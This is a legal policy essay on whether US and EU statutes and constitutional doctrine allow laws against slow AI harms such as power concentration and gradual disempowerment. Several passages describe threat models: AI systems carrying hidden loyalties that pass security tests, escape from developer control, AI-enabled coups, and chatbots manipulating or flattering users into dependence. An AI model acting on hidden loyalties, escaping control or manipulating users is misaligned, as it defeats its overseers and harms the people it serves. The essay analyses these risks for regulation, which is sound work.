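# Legal Limits on Legislating Against Structural and Diffuse AI Harms

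## The harms, and what AI statutes now cover

Legislatures in the United States and the European Union have begun to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but their laws mostly address sudden disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid. Some researchers worry about two slower changes. One is power concentration, in which a small group, company or government might use AI to gain outsized control over everyone else. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which people might lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work those systems depended on. A legislator who wants to act against either runs into legal limits. In the United States these come mostly from the Constitution's guarantees of due process and free speech, its division of power between Congress and the states, and its rules about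 who may sue. In the EU they start with the treaties, which let the Union legislate only for certain purposes. A drafter needs to know which gaps in present law follow from these limits and which ones legislators chose to leave.

### Structural and diffuse harm

The vocabulary of structural AI risk goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the careless engineer or the malicious user. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the environment in which people decide and compete. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody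 misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once. On one account, which historians still dispute, this helped widen the First World War. For AI, they mentioned job displacement, the erosion of privacy, and monopoly if the technology favours big companies.

They also offered a way to tell structure from agency that is useful for lawyers. If one person's behaving better would have reduced the danger a good deal, then accident or misuse is a fair description. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the structure. With an avalanche, they remark, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Law mostly works by imposing duties on particular persons and penalising them for breaches. Structural harm arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the balance of power, without any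 single accident or misuse, so duties on individuals reach it least easily.

Diffuse harm, a related idea, spreads thinly over many people or builds up from many small acts, so that no single event or victim stands out. A lending model that costs each of two million borrowers a few dollars a month does diffuse harm, even if the only cause is an ordinary bug. Structural and diffuse harm often occur together, but they raise different legal problems, because it is hard to say who did wrong in cases of structural harm and who suffered in cases of diffuse harm.

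Accidents and structural harms can overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that a harm can be both accidental and structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay that builds on their article, concedes that a separate category of structural risk would have vague boundaries. Such vagueness is a legal defect in a statute.

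### How people could lose influence, and how a few could take it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. By the paper's figures, labour receives about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

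Suppose AI does most of this work better and more cheaply. Firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that drop it, so managers hand decisions over to AI without anyone having planned the result. As wages shrink relative to the economy, ordinary consumers have less influence over what it produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as states with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation spend money to shape policy and public opinion, and the obvious remedy, redistribution by the state, leaves citizens relying on a government that no longer needs them.

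Two details in this account are awkward for a drafter. The drift can happen while every AI system does exactly what its operators specified, which means that a regulator may find no defect to order anyone to fix. And in the milder form, which Kulveit and colleagues term relative disempowerment, GDP grows and people may even become richer while their say in the economy declines. A statute that counts deaths or dollars would register nothing at all. (In the severe form people cannot afford necessities, but by then a statute comes rather late.)

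The argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and its conclusion is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, but they admit that many of the systems involved have no outside reference point. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies a shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose ground. Someone who doubts that assumption can accept everything the argument says about incentives and still reject its forecast.

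Power concentration can happen faster, and someone intends it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who seizes a state has so far needed human helpers, who can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check in several ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass security tests and that armies later deploy. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and use it to build up power until they could stage a coup. A coup is a crime everywhere, but the preparations may be legal, as when a ministry buys software or a company gives its chief executive wider access than anyone else. So structural conditions make the coup feasible, even though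 the coup itself is plainly misuse.

### Four definitions of harm

A frontier AI statute's definition of harm determines which risks a developer must assess, publish and report. California's legislature first attempted such a definition in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The archived text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers "critical harm", with a list of causes and a catch-all. Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country, and analysts for the California State Assembly described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full definition.

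New York followed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final form of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's almost word for word. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines in point 65.

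| Text | Threshold | Single incident? | Causes that count | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, with no number; for most causes, $500 million in damage is an alternative | No | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; conduct under limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence; other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" | Information that ordinary people can reasonably get elsewhere; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute; harm that the developer's own acts did not cause or materially enable |
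| SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Expert-level help with the same weapons; a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; escape from the control of developer or user | Information publicly accessible elsewhere; lawful activity of the federal government; harm from combined software without a material contribution by the model; loss of equity value |
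| RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Yes | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | No number; a "significant impact on the Union market" | No | None listed, but the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale across the value chain | None |

California made two changes between SB 1047 and SB 53 that matter for slow harms. It dropped the catch-all, and it added the words "single incident", whereas SB 1047 had counted a "series of cyberattacks" together. The dollar figure also doubled, but that hardly matters for slow harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process without a single responsible agent or defining event, in which small disruptions weaken society until some critical event brings on the catastrophe. Even if that event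 were bad enough to meet SB 53's thresholds, the statute would not have covered anything that came before it.

Because of the exclusion for lawful federal activity, neither state law would cover a president who used lawful orders to fill the army with personally loyal AI systems. Secret loyalties may be covered in some cases. A military system that secretly answers to its manufacturer is evading its user's control, which is one of the listed causes, so a violent coup carried out this way could meet the definition, though a bloodless one probably could not.

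California also made its definition of "catastrophic risk" hard to update. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the requirement does not extend to "catastrophic risk". New York's new AI office may recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

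Under the European definition, a risk can qualify through a model's reach in the market, or through actual or foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The state laws have no equivalent of that last phrase. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act leaves uncertainty in place and turns it into a flexible but unclear legal category. The Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show compliance, resolves some of that uncertainty. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other risks themselves, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as one example.

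### A slow scenario

In one hypothetical case, three firms' models come to make most decisions about hiring, lending and public administration over ten years. No model malfunctions and no user breaks the law. Employers, banks and agencies switch because the models are cheaper, and eventually few people can still do the work without them. When a model rejects a job applicant, the next employer tends to use the same model.

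This is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or the RAISE Act because it meets none of the required elements. Nobody dies, lost job offers are not obviously "property" even though both laws include intangible property, and ten years of separate decisions are not one incident. The models also do nothing on the list of causes, since their users put them in charge and can, on paper, remove them. The three developers therefore need not mention the matter in their published safety frameworks. SB 53's whistleblower section would not protect an employee merely for warning the attorney general about it, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply if the warning concerned a breach of some other law.

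Even a sudden version of this scenario would fall outside the statute. Suppose a shared flaw freezes lending for a week and causes $5 billion in losses. The freeze is an incident and may cause enough damage (a fall in share prices would not count), but it involves no weapon, crime or escape. To cover slow harms, a drafter would therefore have to rewrite the list of causes as well as delete "single incident".

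SB 1047 came closer to covering structural and diffuse harms. It had no incident test, and a lawyer could argue that its catch-all for harms to "public safety and security" covers closed credit markets. The argument would probably fail, because closed credit markets are a poor match for those words, and judges tend to read general words at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind. The items earlier in this list are weapons, cyberattacks and crimes.

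The scenario fits the AI Act best. Three models that sort most of Europe's job applicants have reach, and they plausibly affect fundamental rights, above all the right not to suffer discrimination. Since other companies build the models into their own products, the effects can spread along the value chain. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and sorting applications may not need a frontier model. A provider could argue that the harm comes from wide adoption, and as much from its two competitors as from itself. However, a passage of the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, treats market reach as a separate ground for classifying a model as one with systemic risk. Both readings are defensible. The Act clearly regulates each hiring or credit-scoring system individually,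 under its rules for high-risk uses. Those duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* notes, but an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They cover the quality of each system, but not how many decisions are concentrated in three firms.

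### How US courts review a statute

If a US legislature wrote a wider definition, a company that disliked the law would usually ask a federal judge to block it, often before it took effect. The judge would first decide how strictly to examine the law, and that choice often determines the outcome.

Courts apply rational basis review to ordinary economic regulation, which would normally include a tax on data centres. They uphold the law if a legislature could have had any legitimate reason for it, and the government need not produce evidence. Intermediate scrutiny applies to many laws that burden speech without singling out a subject or opinion. The government must show an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny applies above all to content-based rules, which depend on what someone says. The interest must be compelling and the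 law narrowly tailored to it, and governments usually lose. Slow harms are difficult to address under these standards because each stricter one requires better proof that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it. A forecast about institutions over several decades is enough for rational basis review but weak evidence under the two stricter standards.

A law's chances in court also depend on the type of challenge. A company can bring a facial challenge, which asks the court to strike down the whole law, or an as-applied challenge, which asks only that the state not enforce it in one set of circumstances. Facial challenges are meant to be hard to win, and in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) the Supreme Court required the challenger to show that no circumstances exist in which the law would be valid. The standard is easier for challengers to meet in free speech cases, where a law falls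 if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Even so, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court sent two cases about social media laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not examined the full range of what the laws covered. Drafters can take some comfort from this, because a law with many unobjectionable uses can survive the first lawsuit and be blocked only in some applications, particularly if it contains a clause like the one in SB 53 that preserves the rest of the law when a court strikes out a part.

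Three verdicts can sum up how a proposed clause would fare in court. A clause is *barred* if courts would probably strike down any version of it, *burdened* if a narrower version, or one backed by better evidence, could survive, and *open* if it faces no serious legal obstacle. Each verdict applies to a clause rather than to the harm it addresses. A legislature responding to the three firms in the scenario might cap their share of public contracts, make them publish their rejection rates, or forbid their models from recommending a rival's critics for a job, and a court would examine each of these differently. Every verdict is a prediction of how judges would rule, and even an open clause may be a bad law.

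## Defining the harm: vagueness and delegation

A law against slow AI harms has to define them, and a company challenging the law will probably attack the definition first. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth forbids the same to the states and their cities. Under the vagueness doctrine, which judges derive from these clauses, a law is void if people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. A phrase like "loss of human influence over institutions" is far more open to this challenge than SB 53's "more than 50 people". The Constitution generally allows laws against harms that no one can count, although some definitions of slow harm would certainly fail.

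### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Supreme Court explained the two grounds for finding a law vague in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), where it upheld an ordinance restricting noise near schools. A person of ordinary intelligence must have a reasonable chance to know what the law prohibits. The law must also give police, judges and juries explicit standards, because otherwise they make policy themselves, case by case.

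In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California statute that required people stopped on the street by police to produce "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what was credible. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Court also struck down an ordinance that let police disperse suspected gang members and anyone standing around with them.

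The objection that vague laws allow arbitrary enforcement matters to anyone worried about power concentration. Suppose Congress banned AI models that "contribute to undue concentrations of power". Every large AI company arguably builds such models, so the attorney general could prosecute whichever one had displeased the president. The law would then give the government much more power over these companies.

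The leading modern case, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), concerned a federal statute that set a minimum of 15 years in prison for felons who possessed a gun and had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply those closing words, judges imagined an ordinary case of the crime, rather than looking at what the defendant had done, and asked whether it was risky enough. One of Samuel Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and it was unclear whether a judge should count only the chance that such a gun goes off by accident or also the chance that its owner later uses it to commit a crime. After four earlier attempts to interpret the clause, the Court held that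 it violated due process because it combined uncertainty about how to measure the risk with uncertainty about how much risk was enough.

Three years later, in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down similar wording that the government had used to try to deport a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion repeats a concession from *Johnson*, useful to drafters, that the Court does not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. Many valid statutes do this, and the lack of a number does not make them defective. The wording in *Johnson* and *Dimaya* failed because it required courts to apply the standard to an imaginary case.

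A ban on models that "pose a serious risk of eroding human influence" would run into the same trouble. A judge would have to imagine how a typical model spreads through the economy over a decade, and then decide how much erosion is serious. A challenger would quote Kulveit and colleagues on the lack of outside reference points. A rule against rejecting job applicants when no person has read the application also sets no numerical threshold, but a court can apply it to what a specific employer did.

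A drafter also should not simply add slow harms to the end of an existing list. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Johnson* borrows a comparison with colours, in which the phrase "shades of red" is clear on its own but confusing at the end of a list of fire-engine red, light pink, maroon and navy blue. If California added "or comparable harm to society" to SB 53's list of causes, readers would have to guess what the new harms should be comparable to.

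### What makes the test stricter or looser

Courts require more clarity from some laws than from others. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, which sold records, pipes and rolling papers, sued instead of applying for a licence. All eight justices who took part sided with the village.

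Under the opinion, economic regulation gets a looser vagueness test because businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the relevant laws, and can often ask officials what a rule means. The Court also tolerates more imprecision when penalties are civil rather than criminal, and a requirement of knowledge or intent (scienter) can make up for some vagueness. The most important factor is probably whether the law threatens to inhibit constitutional rights, and the test is stricter if the law interferes with speech or association. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticises these categories as blunt, and the case supports that criticism. The village's fines were nominally civil and ran from $10 to $500, but its lawyer conceded that the ordinance was "quasi-criminal". The Court therefore applied a strict version of the test, which the ordinance still passed.

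The ordinance survived the vagueness challenge partly because people in the trade understood its terms. The lower court had complained that "roach clip", a device for holding the end of a marijuana cigarette, was undefined. The justices replied that people in the business knew what it was. AI developers have a similar shared vocabulary for training compute or model weights, but not for disempowerment.

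Supreme Court decisions are hard to reconcile on whether a clear example of prohibited conduct can save a law from a vagueness challenge. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company that challenges a whole law as vague, where no constitutionally protected conduct is at stake, must show that the law is vague in all its applications. A seller of roach clips therefore could not object that the village might also apply its ordinance to paper clips. In 2015, however, the Court said in *Johnson* that clear cases do not save a vague law. It cited its 1921 decision striking down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable. A cautious drafter will therefore not rely on an obvious violation to save a clause.

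On this scale, a rule about hiring software with civil fines gets a lenient reading. A rule about what chatbots tell voters does not.

### The Sherman Act as a counterexample

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to deal with the large industrial trusts. The Act criminalises monopolisation and conspiracies in restraint of trade without setting a threshold for prices, market shares or damage. In 1911 the Supreme Court read it to cover only undue restraints, which made it less certain which business conduct was criminal.

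*Nash v. United States* (1913) tested the result. Prosecutors accused officers of a turpentine company of conspiring to ruin competitors by means that included bidding prices down, spreading false reports about stocks and selling far below cost. The officers argued that a man might go to prison because his honest judgment of what was "undue" differed from a jury's. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that he might, and saw no constitutional problem. The law, he wrote, is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on estimating some matter of degree correctly. A driver who kills someone may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the driving was. The Court still reversed the convictions, because the trial judge had let the jury convict on evidence that might have shown only cheating over the grade of rosin. Holmes's passage remains good law. *Johnson* quotes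 it, and a federal court in Pennsylvania relied on it in 2023, according to Go Syfert's record of citations to *Nash*.

The Sherman Act suggests that legislators can satisfy the vagueness doctrine without defining harm by the number of casualties. It is a criminal statute about economic power. The harm it addresses can build up from acts that look like ordinary competition, as Holmes acknowledged, and can spread over buyers who each lose a few cents.

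The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 now prohibits both "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair" practices towards consumers. The Commission has long treated a small harm to a large number of people as a substantial injury, so the Act effectively covers diffuse harm. In 1994 Congress narrowed unfairness to practices that cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the hotel company Wyndham's argument that it had no fair notice that weak data security could be "unfair".

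The obvious reply is that these words already had a history. Judges had been deciding restraint-of-trade cases for centuries before 1890, and lawyers can read a hundred years of FTC orders and complaints. Disempowerment by AI has nothing comparable, since the best-known account of it dates from 2025. *Nash* only partly supports this reply, because Holmes mentioned the common law but then set it aside and rested his argument on matters of degree. But in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Court explained that the statutes it had upheld used words with a technical or settled common-law meaning, or that the text or subject of the law supplied "a standard of some sort". So a history helps, but a drafter who has none can write the standard into the text.

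*International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914) poses a more serious difficulty. Kentucky let companies combine unless they pushed prices above "real value", which its courts took to mean the price under fair competition and normal conditions. Holmes, a year after *Nash*, held that this was too vague. A businessman cannot be expected to know the price in an imaginary market, even if he can estimate how much he is restraining an actual one. A statute would have the same problem if it defined disempowerment as a loss compared with the influence people would have had without AI, since nobody can observe what that influence would have been. A definition that compares this year's recorded facts with last year's avoids the problem.

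The vagueness doctrine did not require California to set a number of deaths. SB 53's definition also relies on words of degree. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer will "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. SB 1047 would have used "mass casualties" without any number. The doctrine would bar a clause that made "disempowerment" a crime without specifying anything further, but it leaves a lot of room for clauses about the conduct that leads to disempowerment.

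### Cures for a vague clause

The slow scenario with the three firms is a fair test of what a drafter can do.

**Measurable proxies.** Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as AI's share of GDP, which are clear as numbers, but no single company can predict them or change them much. A better trigger uses the company's own records. For example, a state could define "rank" and "reject", then impose duties on any developer whose models rank or reject more than 500,000 job applicants there in a calendar year. Market share would track the harm more closely than a raw count, but someone would have to supply the market total. A state labour department could publish it each January and apply the duty from the following year. Even a clear threshold can be the wrong one, and some developers will split a product in two to stay under it.

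**A knowledge requirement** can make a vague law clearer. In *Hoffman Estates* the justices found the phrase "marketed for use" clear enough, because a shopkeeper can hardly market something for a purpose without intending that purpose. Such a requirement suits power concentration, which somebody usually intends. A legislature could forbid vendors to sell a public agency a system that they know will obey their secret instructions over the agency's. The requirement does much less for gradual disempowerment, where each manager who drops human review intends only to save money. Requiring that a company knowingly cause "disempowerment" also does not help if nobody can say what the company would have to know. A regulator could get around this by sending the company a written finding of fact, such as its share of rejections, and penalising only what the company does afterwards.

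**Safe harbours** describe conduct that definitely complies. The village's guidelines contained one, which allowed a shop to go on displaying white rolling paper. A hiring statute could treat an employer as compliant if every rejected applicant can ask for review by a person with authority to reverse the decision. A safe harbour removes doubt only for those who meet its terms. It also tempts employers to do the minimum, for example by hiring one reviewer to clear 400 files a day, so the drafter has to define "review" as well.

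**Civil penalties.** SB 53 relies on civil fines of up to $1 million per violation, and courts usually apply a more lenient vagueness test to civil laws, but not always. Deportation is formally civil, yet four justices in *Dimaya* applied the strictest test to it because its consequences are so grave. Justice Neil Gorsuch, whose vote made the majority, doubted that civil cases should usually get a weaker test. In a passage reproduced in the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Gorsuch on collateral consequences and due process* (2018), he wrote that civil laws now regularly impose penalties far more severe than those in many criminal statutes. A $1 million fine would matter little to a large AI company, but an order to withdraw its main product might persuade a judge to apply a stricter test.

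Before striking down a state law, a federal court must consider any narrower reading that a state court or the enforcing agency has offered. Under *Hoffman Estates*, administrative rules will often be enough to clarify an economic regulation. The case also shows how guidance can go wrong. When The Flipside's owner asked what the ordinance covered, the village attorney told him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". Testimony from the attorney, the village president and the police chief later revealed confusion about whether it covered certain items. The Court did not strike down the ordinance over this confusion because the village had not yet enforced it. A careful AI statute would require the attorney general to answer written questions within a fixed time, publish the answers, and bar penalties against any company that followed them.

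The vagueness doctrine does not prevent a legislature from imposing a duty to offer human review in hiring if the duty is triggered by something companies can count, the law includes a safe harbour, and the penalties are civil fines.

### Leaving the definition to an agency

Legislators can also state the aim and let an agency work out the details. This reduces vagueness because the agency writes a specific rule before anyone is fined. The Court struck down the criminal law against an "unjust or unreasonable rate" as too vague in a case against a grocer, but it has upheld statutes that tell agencies to set "just and reasonable" rates.

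Congress, however, can delegate only within limits. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress all federal legislative power, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give that power away. Since 1928 the test has been whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and must give courts and the public enough of a standard to check whether the agency has followed the law.

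The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for it. Congress set no rate or cap, but told the Federal Communications Commission to collect what is "sufficient", which for one quarter in 2022 came to 25.2% of the relevant revenues. The challengers wanted a numerical limit. Kagan, writing for six justices, replied that under their theory a statute authorising any charge up to $5 trillion would be constitutional simply because it contained a number. "Sufficient" set both a maximum and a minimum, and the statute specified who should benefit and what kinds of services they should get. Congress could also describe those services as "evolving" and let the agency update them as technology changed, a flexibility that an AI statute would need too.

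The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down under it, both in 1935. One of them let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade, with little guidance beyond the goal of reviving the economy. In 1946 the Court upheld a statute that bears directly on power concentration. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ensure that utility companies' corporate structures did not "unfairly or inequitably distribute voting power" among investors. Although this standard was qualitative, the Court found enough guidance in the rest of the statute.

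A mandate to "preserve human influence in the age of AI" would look more like the codes struck down in 1935, because it would reach every industry. Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole national economy. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that all three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* stress this principle, which lower courts may now develop. Congress would be safer telling an agency to cap the share of hiring and credit decisions that depend on one developer's models at the level needed to give rejected applicants a real chance of a different answer elsewhere. That clause would probably survive a delegation challenge, though the three justices who dissented in 2025 would hold Congress to a stricter standard.

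Private bodies can help with the details. The telecommunications fund relies on a private company for its projections, and the Court accepted this because the Commission makes the final decision. In 1936, by contrast, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding rules for the rest of their industry. Outside AI evaluators could therefore propose thresholds, but a public agency would have to decide whether to adopt them.

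### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

A delegation can be valid and still not cover what the agency wants to do. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide matters of great political and economic significance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity generation away from coal under an old provision of the Clean Air Act.

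The doctrine's position became less certain on 20 February 2026, when the Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency powers law that allows the president to "regulate" imports. Six justices held that this word does not include a power to tax. But according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that relied on major questions. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Venable (2026), a law firm, summarises the plurality as reasoning that a "reasonable interpreter" would expect Congress to use clear rather than general language when handing over its central power to raise money. Notice & Comment reads the opinions as a sign that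 most of the Court, perhaps everyone except Gorsuch, now prefers this "reasonable interpreter" approach, which Barrett had set out in an earlier case.

For slow AI harms, the major questions doctrine is mainly a threat to agencies that rely on old statutes. Suppose the FTC capped the three firms' share of hiring decisions by calling concentration an "unfair method of competition". Even a judge who cares little for the doctrine might doubt that Congress meant to allow this in 1914. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence in a new law that authorises the cap. But it has to think of the remedy in advance, because a closing phrase such as "and other necessary measures" will not support anything large.

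Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, whereas before they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress left "societal harm" undefined, the courts would settle its meaning, and the agency's expertise would carry only persuasive weight. Congress can still authorise an agency to define a term by rule, in which case judges check whether the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. A drafter who wants the agency to choose the threshold should say so in the clause. The change may also help broad delegations survive. In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine had substantially eased concerns about them. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that Kagan cited *Loper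 Bright* while reading the FCC's powers narrowly.

The vagueness doctrine binds state legislators, as it did the village and Chicago, but the federal rules on delegation and deference do not. The nondelegation rule comes from Article I and concerns only Congress, the major questions doctrine is a way of reading Acts of Congress, and *Loper Bright* rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act. States have their own rules. California's courts require the legislature to settle the fundamental policy and give adequate guidance for carrying it out. New York's highest court struck down a health council's indoor smoking rules in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) because the council had made the policy choice itself, and in 2014 it used similar reasoning to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. If New York's legislature wanted the state's new AI office to add slow harms to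 the RAISE Act by rule, it would have to choose the harms itself and leave the office to work out how to measure them.

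## Restricting what models say and how they persuade

Some slow harms work through speech, and a legislature may have no power to ban them even if it can define them precisely. A chatbot might gradually persuade its users to adopt its developer's politics, or flatter a lonely teenager into dependence. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth extends that rule to the states. Neither amendment binds private companies, so a developer may train its model to refuse political questions, but a state that ordered it to do so would have to justify the order in court, probably under strict scrutiny.

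### Whose speech a model's output might be

Today's models have no constitutional rights, so the First Amendment protects their output only if restricting it affects the rights of some person or company. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to say that restrictions do affect such rights. Their reasons are that developers may have a right to speak through the models they create and, more importantly, that users have a right to hear what a model tells them and to use it in their own speech.

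The argument from listeners' rights applies even if the speaker has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request "communist political propaganda" from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. An American who wanted the *Peking Review* could claim First Amendment protection, even though the foreign governments that published such material could hardly do so. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) treats AI developers much like publishers, who remain liable for defamation and other kinds of speech that the law has long punished.

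Salib (2024) takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that when a model produces a sentence, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, because the developer has never seen the sentence and could not have predicted it, and the user did not write it. He would put model output in one of the First Amendment's less protected categories, where a safety law would face an easier test. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their theory of "speech certainty", as Lawfare describes it, holds that words are speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying as he says it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights* notes that this would exclude the output of all algorithms trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The exclusion would be broad, since such algorithms also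 rank most social media feeds.

Salib's argument is strong against developers' speech claims but weaker against listeners'. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* says that Florida obviously could not forbid ChatGPT to criticise Governor Ron DeSantis. Hardly anyone would disagree, but this conclusion is hard to explain if model output is nobody's speech. The example should also trouble anyone worried about power concentration, because a government that could dictate what every model says about it would have great power over public opinion.

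*A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) proposes a middle course in which courts would decide case by case how far humans had shaped an output. They would ask, for example, how much of the training data people had written and whether the user's prompt had made a real difference. Current chatbots would keep their protection under this approach, but some future system might lose it. A judge could apply such a test, but a legislator could not know in advance which models it would protect.

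### What judges have said

The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case about social media laws in Texas and Florida. Five justices agreed that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a balance of views it prefers. They did not decide whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is also protected. Justice Barrett, who joined them, asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides which posts are hateful. The Florida case is ongoing. In June 2026, the trial judge again treated content moderation as protected but sent the dispute to trial (Masnick, 2026).

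The best-known ruling on chatbots themselves is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. She sued the company for wrongful death and other claims. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the company argued the First Amendment barred the suit and compared its characters to the computer-controlled ones in video games. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News.

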